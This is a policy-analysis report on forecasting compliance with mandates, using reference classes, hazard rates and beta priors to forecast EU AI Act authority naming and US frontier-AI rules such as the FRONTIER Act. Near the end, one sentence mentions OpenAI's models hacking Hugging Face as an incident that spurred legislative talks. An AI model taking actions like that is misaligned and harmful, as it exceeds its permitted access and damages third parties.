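John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt a structure because outsiders expect it, then keep it separate from their daily work. They called this decoupling. A school, for example, can satisfy its authority by having the right departments and certificates, whatever happens in class. Organisations avoid inspection because it would expose the gap. Meyer and Rowan add that outside bodies often avoid inspecting too, because accepting the paperwork is easier and preserves everyone's confidence.

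A central authority's compliance count can be high without showing how much has changed in practice. CMS checked whether hospitals' price files had the required fields but did not routinely check whether the prices were right. DHS judged states against a shorter list of requirements than the law's. The European Commission hardly ever opens a case when a member state has passed a law but does not apply it. Heugens and Lander similarly found that organisations that conformed to expectations tended to gain symbolic benefits such as reputation, with little effect on their substantive performance.

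Decoupling can be temporary. Most hospitals that bought certified software in 2012 but lacked the basic functions had them six years later. The programme's money and its stricter later stages probably helped. SORNA, whose grant penalty never grew, shows no similar progress.

A rule can fail even when everyone complies with it. Chayes and Chayes give the example of whaling, where countries kept to the agreed quotas but whale numbers collapsed because the quotas were too high. SB 53 carries the same risk because each AI developer writes its own danger thresholds.

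### Limits of the comparison

This analysis rests on fourteen rules from eight cases, and the rules are not independent. Ten are American, and several come from the same centre, so a pattern specific to CMS or the European Commission may look like a general one.

Every rule that reached 80% was either easy to check or backed by a lot of money or a penalty that residents felt, and no other rule was. But with so few rules and eight candidate predictors, at least one of the 28 possible pairs of predictors would probably fit quite well by luck. The pattern would deserve more trust if it also held for mandates that nobody had examined before proposing it.

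The causes also came together, so their effects are hard to separate. Hospitals faced incentives and payment cuts under one law, and NIH gave universities a better tracking tool in the same year that it began withholding grants. Only the electronic-records studies had good comparisons between institutions with more and less at stake, and they tested the incentive payments but not the penalties.

The selection of cases is a bigger problem, and it biases the rates in both directions. Campaign groups and journalists are more likely to measure compliance with rules that institutions are ignoring, while the agency in charge of a rule is more likely to define compliance generously. Mandates that nobody measured are missing altogether, and they may include both quiet successes and forgotten rules.

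Chayes and Chayes doubt even the idea of a general compliance rate. They ask how Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia should count against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Counting by border gives 60% compliance, which is not a useful measure of Iraq's conduct. Hospitals and papers are easier to count than invasions, but most of these totals still give a missing allergy list the same weight as a missing backup.

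The orchestra problem also applies to the centres that write the rules. Legislatures tend to pass what they expect institutions to accept, so demanding rules are under-represented in records of past mandates. California and New York, for example, dropped compulsory outside checks from their AI safety laws. The high uptake of safety frameworks is therefore not direct evidence of how developers would have responded to such checks.

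## Turning past cases into a forecast

Fourteen related rules are too few to support a statistical model, but a forecaster can still use them in an orderly way:

1. Write a question that an outsider could settle.
2. Choose a reference class of past mandates.
3. Find that class's compliance rate at the same number of months after the deadline.
4. Adjust the rate for known differences, such as a weaker penalty.
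5. Widen the range to allow for the small number of cases.
6. Update when new counts appear.

The cybersecurity directive NIS2 and the EU AI Act's duty to name regulators make a good worked example, because the same 27 states had to comply with both.

### Writing a question that can be settled

The answer to a 2025 forecasting question such as "Will most EU states transpose NIS2 by 1 January 2026?" depends on what counts as transposition. *NIS 2*, a tracker by the consultancy Wavestone, lists 20 states with an approved law on that date, but only 11 of them had also finished the accompanying cybersecurity framework. Austria published its law on 23 December 2025, but the law entered into force only on 1 October 2026, according to *NIS2 across the EU* (2026).

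| What the question counts | States on 1 January 2026, of 27 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Law approved | 20 | 74% |
| Law in force | At most 19 | 70% |
| Law approved and framework finished | 11 | 41% |

The answer is "yes" under the first two wordings and "no" under the third. Hospital price files showed the same gap between formal and full compliance.

Who judges compliance matters as much as the wording. According to ECSO's *NIS2 Directive Transposition Tracker*, the European Commission treats transposition as complete only once a state has also adopted the secondary legislation. By that standard, eight states had finished by May 2025. Two months later, ICTTF's *Has Your Country Transposed the NIS2 Directive* (2025) counted 14. All six additional states were among the 19 that the Commission had listed as late in *Commission calls on 19 Member States to fully transpose the NIS2 Directive*.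 Some of the six may have finished during those two months, but ICTTF notes that the Commission had warned several states that already had a law.

The Commission isn't always the stricter judge, either. It did not warn Malta or Romania in May 2025, but Wavestone still listed both as lacking a finished framework eight months later. Whoever writes a forecast question should therefore name one judge and specify what happens if the deadline is postponed or if that judge stops counting, as the US health technology office has now done for electronic records.

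A usable question about the AI Act might read: "On 2 August 2027, how many of the 27 EU member states will have a legal act in force that names both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, according to the Future of Life Institute's overview? If the overview is more than three months old, a named lawyer will check the national laws. The question stands even if the EU moves its deadlines." The question needs the number 27 because the Future of Life Institute also lists Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, where the Act does not yet apply. Asking for a number is also safer than asking whether "most" states will comply, because a dispute over one state would change the count by only one but could reverse a yes-or-no answer.

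### Measuring how fast late institutions comply

The reference class for the on-time rate can be fairly large. The five recent directives already described had 22 late states on average, and two more can be added. The Commission sent letters to 24 states over the directive on critical entities, according to DataGuidance, and to 22 over rules on electronic evidence due in February 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission opens infringement procedures against member states* (2026). Across all seven, the number of late states ranged from 18 to 26 and again averaged about 22, so roughly one state in six was on time.

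To forecast what happens after the deadline, we need the hazard rate, the monthly chance that a late institution complies. If B institutions are late at the start of a period and A are still late at the end, t months later, the average rate is:

h = ln(B/A) / t

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula uses a logarithm because the pool of late institutions shrinks as they comply, so the same monthly rate produces fewer new compliers each month. (Strictly, h is a continuous rate. An h of 11.1% means a 10.5% chance of complying within one month.)

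| Period | Late at start | Late at end | Months | Monthly hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2024 to 7 May 2025 | 23 | 19 | 6.7 | ln(23/19) / 6.7 = 2.9% |
| 7 May 2025 to 8 July 2026 | 19 | 4 | 14.0 | ln(19/4) / 14.0 = 11.1% |

At 2.9% a month, it would take two years for half of the late states to finish, compared with about six months at 11.1%. The 8% average for the whole period doesn't show this change.

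The change is probably real. Four states finished in the first period and 15 in the second. If the true rate had been constant, a split this lopsided would have occurred only about 1% of the time.

### Did the warnings speed states up?

The faster period began on 7 May 2025, the day the Commission sent reasoned opinions to the 19 late states. The dates of the national laws in Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation* suggest that these warnings explain only part of the change. Denmark's law dates from the day before the warnings. Slovenia's followed on 31 May, so the bill must already have been well advanced. Hungary's decree of 3 July looks more like a response, since it came four days before the two-month deadline for replies. Portugal, Germany and Austria passed their laws in December, seven months after the warnings.

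The way the Commission counts may also explain part of the speed-up. A state that passed its main law before May 2025 and added the secondary rules afterwards would be counted in the second period, although it did most of the work in the first.

The Commission's later referral of the Netherlands to the court, in July, had even less influence on the Dutch law, because the lower house had already approved it in April 2026, according to Telecompaper's *NIS2, CER laws to take effect in Netherlands from 15 August*.

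Other cases had mixed results. In April 2026 the European Commission sent Slovakia a letter about a rule that made drivers of foreign-registered cars pay more for diesel, and Slovakia ended the rule a week later. The Commission called this a success story, but the rule was due to expire in mid-May anyway. Romania's late payments to pharmacies continued through a letter and two reasoned opinions, and the case reached the court after 27 months.

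The sister directive on critical entities gives a check on the overall pace. The number of late states fell from 24 in November 2024 to seven in April 2026, when the Commission took those seven to court, according to Agence Europe. That is a fall of about 7% a month, compared with 9% for NIS2 measured from the same letters. So the average NIS2 rate seems fairly ordinary. Its slow start may just reflect how long a bill takes to pass, in which case the rate would have risen even without warnings.

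### Applying the NIS2 rates to the AI regulators

States had to name their AI regulators by 2 August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's count of 17 June 2026 came 10.5 months later. To find where NIS2 stood after 10.5 months, start with the 19 states that were late after 6.7 months and apply the faster rate for the remaining 3.8:

19 × e^(−0.111 × 3.8) ≈ 12.4

That leaves 12 or 13 states late and 14 or 15 finished. The Future of Life Institute found nine.

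The AI Act's own hazard rate has been much lower. *Ready, Set, Regulate* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that Ireland was among the first six states to name their authorities when it announced its own on 16 September 2025. Over the next nine months, the number of late states fell from 21 to 18, a rate of 1.7% a month. Because only three states complied in that time, the true monthly rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 4%.

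Adjusting for the weaker pressure from the Commission would have improved the forecast. Applying only the slower NIS2 rate for all 10.5 months would have given a forecast of 10 states, close to the actual nine. Choosing that rate would not have required much hindsight, because most of the faster period had not happened by August 2025 and a forecaster then would have had little else to use.

The range should also be wider. If each state finished independently, chance alone would give a range of 6 to 14 states at the slow rate and 10 to 19 at the fast rate. A forecaster unsure which rate applied should have given a range of about 6 to 19. An even wider range would have been reasonable because states are not independent, and events such as the proposal to amend the AI Act affect all of them at once.

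The count of nine should then change the forecaster's belief about which rate applies. The chance of seeing exactly nine states is about 1.5% if the full NIS2 curve applies and 15% if only the slow rate does, so the count is about ten times as likely under the slow rate. A forecaster who had put 70% on the full curve, or odds of 7 to 3, should divide those odds by ten. That gives 0.7 to 3, or a probability of about 19% for the full curve.

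That drop is probably too sharp, again because the states are not independent. If the 27 states provide only as much information as half as many independent states, the ratio falls to about three to one, and the forecaster should still put 43% on the full curve.

Germany became the tenth state in late July 2026. The slow rate would bring the total to about 12 by early December, and the fast rate would bring it to about 16. Weighting the two by either set of updated probabilities gives 13 or 14. The 12 states that had taken partial steps by June are a reason to forecast a higher number, and a first letter from the Commission would be another.

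In research on forecasting tournaments, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) lists frequent updating among the key predictors of accuracy. More diligent people may also update more, so updating itself may not explain all of the difference in accuracy.

### Combining eight cases with a prior belief

Estimating a hazard rate requires dated counts, which many mandates don't have. A cruder approach is to count the past cases in which most institutions complied by about the deadline. Judged by the rules in the opening table, two of the eight cases qualify, hospitals' electronic records and AI developers' safety frameworks. The raw rate is 25%, but eight cases are too few to establish a rate precisely, and most forecasters also have some opinion before they see the data.

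The beta distribution combines the two. It uses two numbers, a and b, to describe how plausible each possible rate between 0% and 100% is. Roughly, a forecaster whose belief is Beta(a, b) is as confident as someone who has seen a successes and b failures, and their average estimate is a / (a + b). After s new successes and f new failures, the belief becomes Beta(a + s, b + f).

A forecaster might start with a weak belief, Beta(2, 2), that about half of such mandates succeed on time. After two successes and six failures, the belief becomes Beta(4, 8), and the estimate falls to 4/12, or 33%. The 90% range for the true rate runs from 14% to 56%.

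| Belief beforehand | After 2 successes in 8 | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion, Beta(1, 1) | Beta(3, 7) | 30% | 10–55% |
| About half, weakly held, Beta(2, 2) | Beta(4, 8) | 33% | 14–56% |
| About 80%, firmly held, Beta(8, 2) | Beta(10, 8) | 56% | 36–74% |

The optimist in the last row began with a prior equivalent to ten cases, so the eight real cases moved the estimate only part of the way toward the observed success rate. With 20 successes in 80 cases, the forecaster in the middle row would have a range of 19% to 34%.

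The result also depends on how we classify the cases. We count NIH's 49% compliance rate for research papers in 2008 as a failure, but counting it as a success would raise the middle estimate from 33% to 42%. The beta calculation assumes that the cases are independent and typical of the mandate in question. These eight are neither, so the real uncertainty is larger than the table shows.

### How well outside-view forecasts do

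Most of the evidence on forecasting from past cases, often called taking the outside view, comes from construction. In 2003 the British government made reference class forecasting compulsory for its large projects. Under this method, planners raise a project's cost estimate by a percentage based on how far similar projects overran. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average overrun fell from 38% before the change to 5% among 39 large transport projects approved after it.

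Some of that fall is automatic, because a bigger budget is harder to exceed. The comparison is also uneven, since the 38% comes from 50 public projects of many kinds over the previous 20 years. The method removed most of the average error but did not make individual projects predictable. British project costs still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, and varied more than those of 68 American projects that did not use the method.

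Park also compared how often projects stayed within budget. British planners set budgets meant to be enough half the time, and 62% of projects met them. American planners aimed for 70% and achieved 53%. Park considers the British result a success for the method, but with only 39 projects, a true rate of 50% would produce a result at least that good about one time in ten. The American shortfall is much too large to be due to chance.

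Park included only completed projects and notes that many of the worst were cancelled. A forecaster who collects past mandates can make the same mistake by leaving out rules that the centre abandoned.

Other studies disagree about the method's accuracy. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical application and empirical evaluation of reference class forecasting for project management*, compared it with two standard techniques on real projects and found it best for both cost and time. Park points out, though, that such tests "forecast" projects that had already finished. Themsen (2019), in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, argues that the method is inaccurate. The British government has kept it and added much more data, according to its report *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*.

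Forecasting compliance is more like forecasting political events than construction costs. In four political forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US government between 2011 and 2015, researchers gave randomly chosen entrants up to an hour of training that covered base rates and comparison classes. The trained entrants' error scores were 6% to 12% lower than those of untrained entrants. Forecasts that entrants said they had based on a comparison class were also more accurate than others.

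Nobody seems to have run a similar test on compliance with mandates. The US government's forecasts for REAL ID driving licences are one small example, in which the past trend alone was more accurate than an adjustment based on a single earlier case.

### The objection that AI has no reference class

Critics can reply that past cases don't help forecast compliance with rules for a new technology. Park acknowledges that past rates mislead if the future differs from the past, and no government had regulated advanced AI models before the 2020s. *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches*, a study of Australian road projects, identifies collecting enough similar projects as the main challenge even for roads, which governments have built for centuries.

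The objection is strongest for questions about the technology itself, such as whether a safety test will detect a dangerous model. Compliance depends more on the institutions. When Greece names an AI regulator, its ministers have to agree on a body and get a law through parliament, much as they did for cybersecurity. Many of the tournament questions also looked unique, such as whether a no-fly zone would be imposed over Syria, and comparison classes still seemed to help.

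But the AI regulators also show the limits of this reply. NIS2 was about as close a match as a forecaster could hope to find, with the same states, the same Commission and a deadline less than ten months earlier. Its full curve still overestimated the result by five or six states. A forecaster using a looser match, such as hospitals to predict AI developers, should expect larger errors.

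## Forecasts for national AI standards and model-deployment rules

No US federal law yet requires AI developers to pass a safety check before releasing a model, so a compliance forecast has to include the chance that Congress never passes one. We estimate about a 25% chance of a binding federal safety law for frontier developers by the end of 2027. If one passes, nearly all the large developers would probably file any documents it requires on time, but fewer than half would pass a strict outside check.

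### The voluntary scheme

An executive order on advanced AI that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The agencies also had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

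The order Trump signed was narrower than an earlier draft. He had planned to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the earlier draft gave the government much longer to review each model.

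The agencies seem to have met their deadline or missed it by a few days. The White House went through the framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August, according to Goryachev's blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026). Companies may submit a model for testing up to 30 days before release. But the government had not published the framework by 9 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent Trump a coalition letter asking him to release it. Outsiders cannot calculate a compliance rate while the terms are secret.

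On 29 September six AI companies signed a second voluntary agreement with Trump, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The White House was considering whether to make the agreement binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

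### The bills before Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years but let states regulate how people use AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Industry, civil society and labour groups all objected, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

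Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Outside groups quoted by Capitol Releases praised it for overriding fewer state laws and strengthening the audits. The table is based on the bill's text and the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Trahan's office.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties, on top of those of lower tiers |
|---|---|---|
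| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by its release; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
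| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Hire a government-licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The FRONTIER Act differs from California's SB 53 mainly in that it counts spending when defining a large developer. A start-up with $100 million in yearly revenue that had spent $2 billion on training would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act but not under SB 53, whose threshold is $500 million in yearly revenue. The FRONTIER Act's fines are also heavier, at up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. A developer whose framework was one year late could be fined $365 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

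The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, provisionally for 45 days and then for 90 days at a time. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million a day. In return, states could not impose new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports, which would affect the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

Senate negotiators have discussed a similar power. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that their draft would require companies to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe release, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published the text and disagreed over who should test the models.

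By 29 September the Senate talks had stalled, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The FRONTIER Act has three sponsors from each party, but in September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action after the bill's referral to committee on 23 July. Bills that have not passed by 3 January 2027 lapse and must be reintroduced in the new Congress.

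Any bill the new Congress passes would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. Trump's June order ruled out mandatory licensing of models, but the White House has since considered making the September agreement binding.

Only 1% or 2% of bills in recent Congresses became law, and even popular AI bills move slowly. A bill that lets victims sue over sexual deepfakes passed the Senate in January 2026, and Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it at that stage in August. Our estimate of 25% is much higher than the base rate because congressional leaders rarely negotiate over an ordinary bill and companies rarely ask for one, whereas OpenAI wants mandatory safety evaluations before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two parties would still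 have to agree on how far to override state laws, so a plausible range is 10% to 45%.

### China and South Korea

China has required companies to file many generative AI services with the government since August 2023. A company that offers the public a service able to influence public opinion must first pass a security assessment. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, said 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, including 238 that year.

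The regulator did not say how many services should have filed, so the figure does not give a compliance rate. Nearly all well-known chatbots have probably filed, since the government can order an unfiled service offline. Smaller services may have escaped notice. The count also doesn't measure whether the filed models are safe, and the assessment covers political content as well as other harms.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It sets safety duties for the most computationally demanding models and requires labels on generated content. The government said it would hold off on fines for at least a year. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, so the delay probably matters less to a large developer than a similar delay would under the FRONTIER Act. We know of no published compliance rate.

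### Three factors

Each forecast multiplies three numbers:

expected compliance = chance of a rule × chance that it reaches its deadline unchanged × share that complies

The past cases help most with the second number. Of the fourteen rules with measured uptake, twelve reached their first deadline without a postponement. The exceptions were REAL ID and the European register of trial results. Adding the AI Act's high-risk rules, which the EU postponed by 16 months, lowers the share to 12 of 15, or 80%. The American trial-results law could also count as a failure, because its detailed regulation came out only in 2016, nine years after the law. That would lower the share to 11 of 15, or 73%.

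Our forecasts start from about 75%, and we lower them where a rule faces more political trouble. A rule that reaches its deadline may still not last. The White House replaced its first safeguards for federal AI about four months after they took effect, and China's top court began to reverse its publication rule after seven and a half years.

The forecasts in the table are our own. Each range should contain the true share about 80% of the time, if the rule exists and has not changed. Shares are as of the deadline unless otherwise noted.

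| Forecast | Rule exists | Unchanged | Share complying | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU states with both AI authorities named on 31 December 2027 | 100% | 95% | 74%, or 20 of 27 (15–24) | 70% |
| Large US agencies publishing a newly required AI document, due by the end of 2028 | 80% | 75% | 65% (45–85%) | 39% |
| The same agencies with every newly required safeguard in place, due by the end of 2028 | 80% | 75% | 20% (5–40%) | 12% |
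| American states meeting a federal AI standard at the end of 2031, two years after the deadline: no money attached | 15% | 60% | 10% (2–25%) | 1% |
| The same, with a small grant at stake | 5% | 60% | 30% (15–50%) | 1% |
| The same, with a large grant at stake | 3% | 60% | 85% (60–100%) | 2% |
| Hospitals or universities filing a required AI document, due by the end of 2029 | 15% | 75% | 50% (25–75%) | 6% |
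| The same institutions passing an outside check | 15% | 75% | 20% (10–40%) | 2% |
| Large developers publishing a safety framework under a federal law passed by the end of 2027 | 25% | 70% | 95% (80–100%) | 17% |
| The same developers passing a strict audit | 25% | 70% | 45% (20–75%) | 8% |
| Large developers passing a strict audit under Illinois law by the end of 2028 | 100% | 70% | 45% (20–75%) | 32% |

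In these products, a missing or altered rule counts as zero compliance. Institutions might still comply with an altered rule, so the products are not forecasts of how safely anyone will behave.

### EU states and American agencies

Ten EU states had named both AI authorities by the end of July 2026, leaving 17 states and 17 months until the end of 2027. NIS2, the cybersecurity directive, is the closest reference class. At its early rate of 2.9% a month, the number still late would be:

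17 × e^(−0.029 × 17) ≈ 10.4

That gives 16 or 17 states that have finished. The later NIS2 rate of 11.1% gives 24, and the AI regulators' slow rate of 1.7% gives 14.

We forecast 20 states, more than the early NIS2 rate implies, because 12 states had taken partial steps by June and the high-risk rules begin on 2 December 2027. We would lower the forecast to about 17 if fewer than 13 states had finished by the end of March, and raise it to about 22 if the Commission sent formal letters before mid-2027.

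The White House budget office issued government-wide AI rules in March 2024 and April 2025, so another one with a deadline before the end of 2028 seems likely. In 2024, 63% of the 35 large agencies that had to publish AI compliance plans did so on time. Agencies now have more practice, but a government shutdown delayed their last round of AI inventories, so we forecast only a slightly higher rate, 65%, for the next required document.

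Safeguards are harder to put in place, and only two of 12 agencies reported having all of them by the April 2026 deadline. We add a few points to the forecast because agencies have already done some of the work. If the next yearly inventories show that most of the 12 have complete safeguards, not counting systems they merely reclassified, the forecast should rise to about 35%.

### American states, hospitals and universities

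A federal AI standard that states must carry out is unlikely soon, because the main bills regulate developers directly and restrict what states may add. If Congress did pass one, state compliance would depend heavily on federal funding. Without funding, the best comparison is the spread of state laws modelled on California's, which New York and Illinois had adopted by 2026. Including California, that is three of 50 states, or 6%, and we raise our forecast to 10% to allow for more time.

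When a small grant is at stake, we start from the compliance rate for SORNA, the sex-offender register law, which about a third of states and territories had met three years after its deadline. We forecast slightly less than that for an AI standard because it would need technical staff that many states lack. When a large grant is at stake, we start from the drinking-age law, which every state had followed within 21 months of the first cut in highway money. We lower that 100% to 85% because running an AI regulator is harder than passing one law, and because the Supreme Court limits how much money Congress can threaten to withhold.

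The 60% chance of survival is based on how earlier grant-backed rules fared. Congress suspended most of the cuts under the Prison Rape Elimination Act, and DHS postponed REAL ID several times. A bill tying AI rules to highway or Medicaid money would change these forecasts most, mainly by making the outcome in the third row far more likely.

Suppose CMS ordered each hospital to list its clinical AI tools and test them before use. The price rule is the natural comparison because it involved the same hospitals and regulator and a file that outsiders could inspect. Just after that rule took effect, 51% of hospitals had posted a price file and 27% met CMS's criteria. For the AI rule, we keep the first figure almost unchanged and lower the second to 20%, since a hospital may not know about every AI tool in the software it buys.

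Two years after the deadline, about 90% of institutions might have filed and 45% might pass. Paying institutions in advance to comply would justify a higher forecast, although hospitals' electronic records improved slowly despite billions of dollars in funding.

Universities would probably start at a similar level, given NIH's estimate that researchers deposited 56% of papers in the first five months of its requirement. Whether a funder automatically holds back grants when the AI procedure is missing matters more. NIH's compliance rate reached 82% soon after it began holding back grants, so we expect about 80% of universities would file within two years under such a system, compared with 65% or 70% if funders only sent reminders.

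### Frontier developers

Developers' safety frameworks are the easiest document to forecast. All five of the best-known American developers had one when SB 53 took effect, and a fine of up to $1 million a day would be hard to ignore. We forecast 95% rather than 100% because the FRONTIER Act's spending test could bring in less experienced companies, and because Meta's refusal to sign the European code shows that a large developer will sometimes refuse to cooperate. A public refusal by one of the five would lower the forecast to about 85%. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will be an early test of the forecast.

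The timetable in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) could make full compliance harder. The Commerce Department would have 180 days from the law's passage to write minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, and developers would have to publish the frameworks about six months later, within a year of passage. But federal agencies often miss such deadlines, as the White House budget office did with its first AI guidance. A similar delay would leave developers writing frameworks without knowing the minimum requirements.

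The bill treats licensed verifiers differently. Very large developers would have to hire one within a year of the government licensing a verifier with room for new clients. If licensing ran late, the deadline would move back too, so a forecaster should not put a calendar date on that duty.

No reference class fits the outside check well. HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, found that 54% of hospitals met every requirement it tested in early 2023. The AI companies averaged 53% on their White House commitments, but that figure is an average of indicators, not the share of companies that kept every promise. We adjust down to 45% because an audit would examine practices that companies don't disclose on their websites. The bill makes "passing" ambiguous, since auditors must report whether a developer has "substantially complied" with its framework and separately list any material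 deviations. We count an audit as passed only if it lists no material deviations. If "substantially complied" were enough, our forecast would be closer to 75%, partly because each developer would choose and pay its auditor.

Illinois's audits, due from 2028, don't require Congress to act. The main risk is that a federal law might override them first, although the FRONTIER Act would replace them with its own audits. The first few published audit summaries would be better evidence than any comparison with hospitals. If most of them listed a material deviation, the 45% forecast should fall to about 25%.

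### How far the objections move the numbers

The compliance rate can vary widely when a rule covers only a handful of companies. If a law covered eight large developers, each late framework would lower the rate by 12.5 points. If each developer had a 95% chance of filing on time, independently of the others, the chance of all eight doing so would be only 66%. This doesn't change our central forecast, but it is a good reason for wide ranges, and it is why our range for strict audits runs from 20% to 75%.

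Fast-changing models are a bigger problem, because the FRONTIER Act would require a report for each new or substantially modified model. A developer that releases six models a year and has a 95% chance of filing each report on time has a 74% chance of filing all six on time. Our forecast for a full year of compliance with those reports should therefore start about 20 points below our forecast for frameworks.

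The definition of a frontier model could also become outdated. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, the compliance rate could stay near 95% while the law covered fewer of the dangerous models. We have not lowered our forecasts for this risk because they measure compliance with the rule as written, but a forecast of safety should account for it.

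Recent experience only partly supports the objection that a serious accident would make past rates irrelevant because frightened governments can act quickly. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, senators negotiated and OpenAI asked for mandatory rules, but the Senate talks still stalled. An accident that killed people would probably have a much larger effect, and we would raise the chance of a federal law by the end of 2027 from 25% to about 60%. Lawmakers would also be more likely to rewrite the rule before its deadline, so we would lower its chance of survival from 70% to 50%. The product for frameworks would rise from 17% to about 29%.

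Enforcement of existing rules might also become faster. States sped up their compliance with REAL ID as the airport penalty approached. A similar scare could plausibly raise the forecast for federal agencies' safeguards from 20% to 40%, because an agency can switch off a risky system in a day. It would have less effect on EU states, which would still need to pass laws.

The uncertainty about Congress matters more than any of these objections. The product for frameworks is 7% if the chance of a federal law is 10%, and 30% if the chance is 45%. Raising the share that files on time from 80% to 100% only increases the product from 14% to about 18%.
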